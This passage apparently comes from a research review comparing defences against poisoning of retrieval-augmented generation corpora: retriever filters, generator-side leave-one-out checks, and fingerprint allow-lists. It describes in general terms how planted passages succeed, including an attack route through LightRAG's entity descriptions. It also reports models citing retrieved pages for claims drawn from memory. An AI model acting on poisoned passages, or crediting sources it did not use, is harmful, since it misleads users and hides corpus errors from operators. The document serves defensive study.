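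Stopping poisoned text is a different task from recognising false text. RAGPart compares the vectors of a document's fragments with the vector of the whole document, and RAGMask hides selected words to see how much the similarity score changes. Both look for text crafted to rank highly, so they might miss an ordinary sentence with the wrong date.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to training for truth by training a retriever to rank down fabricated facts, contradictions and misleading reasoning. On NQ corpora in which 5–30% of the text was poisoned, attacks then succeeded less often, but some still worked.

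Screening passages during retrieval also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the generator can't recover a true passage it never receives. A retriever scores each passage separately, so even perfect scores wouldn't reveal one-sidedness or misleading combinations, which only appear when the passages are read together.

### The case for checking in the generator

The generator processes the question and all the selected passages together, and it usually has more factual knowledge than the retriever. Ahmed and colleagues argue that models must assess whether evidence still applies as well as interpret its content. Their models at the 70-billion-parameter scale could do this once they had the guidance's expiry date.

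Hu and colleagues also favour checking the link between evidence and conclusion. Their monitor checks whether any single post directly supports a claim and gives its assessment to the model before the model decides. This improved the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points without changing the posts. The same rule would cast doubt on sound conclusions that depend on several passages, so it works better as a warning than as a ban.

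Kumar and colleagues added a check to their trained retriever. The generator answers the question again with each passage left out in turn, and the check filters out passages whose absence changes the answer suspiciously. Measured attack success fell to zero in every configuration they defended. With five passages, the check takes six runs of the generator instead of one. It may also work less well when a single true passage supplies the answer, since removing that passage would change the answer too.

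The main objection is that models often don't use what they learned in training, as GPT-5.5's medical answers showed, and that their training may include nothing relevant to private or very recent facts.

Citations can also mislead when the model correctly trusts its memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced a fact with a different value in every retrieved passage that contained it. In the four tested models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims that came from memory still carried a citation, even though no retrieved passage contained the original value any longer. Users may credit a false page with a true answer unless they follow the link and find the contradiction. The operator also gets no signal that the corpus needs correcting.

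### The case for controlling sources

An operator can confirm that a document came from an approved source without knowing whether its contents are true. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) argues this from tests on building regulations. Its most effective defence "judged no content at all". It kept a list of approved documents' digital fingerprints and excluded any document whose fingerprint wasn't listed, which stopped all planted passages from reaching the model as passages.

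Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that strict controls on what enters a corpus could make their soft-failure attack less effective. Such controls suit a closed corpus much better than live web search. They don't address honest errors in approved documents, or a collection of approved documents that all take one side. Source ratings extend the idea to the web, but they don't catch text planted on trusted sites.

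New documents are the hardest case. The fingerprint list can't distinguish a poisoned document from a genuine amendment that nobody has registered yet, and people consulting regulations particularly need the amendments. In the tests, excluding an unregistered amendment did no apparent harm, but only because the filter had a gap. LightRAG also builds a graph of the things its documents mention and writes a description of each thing. The amendment's wording reached the model through those descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases the researchers could measure, and the attacks that still succeeded used the same route. Closing the gap would stop those attacks but also keep new rules from users until someone approved them.
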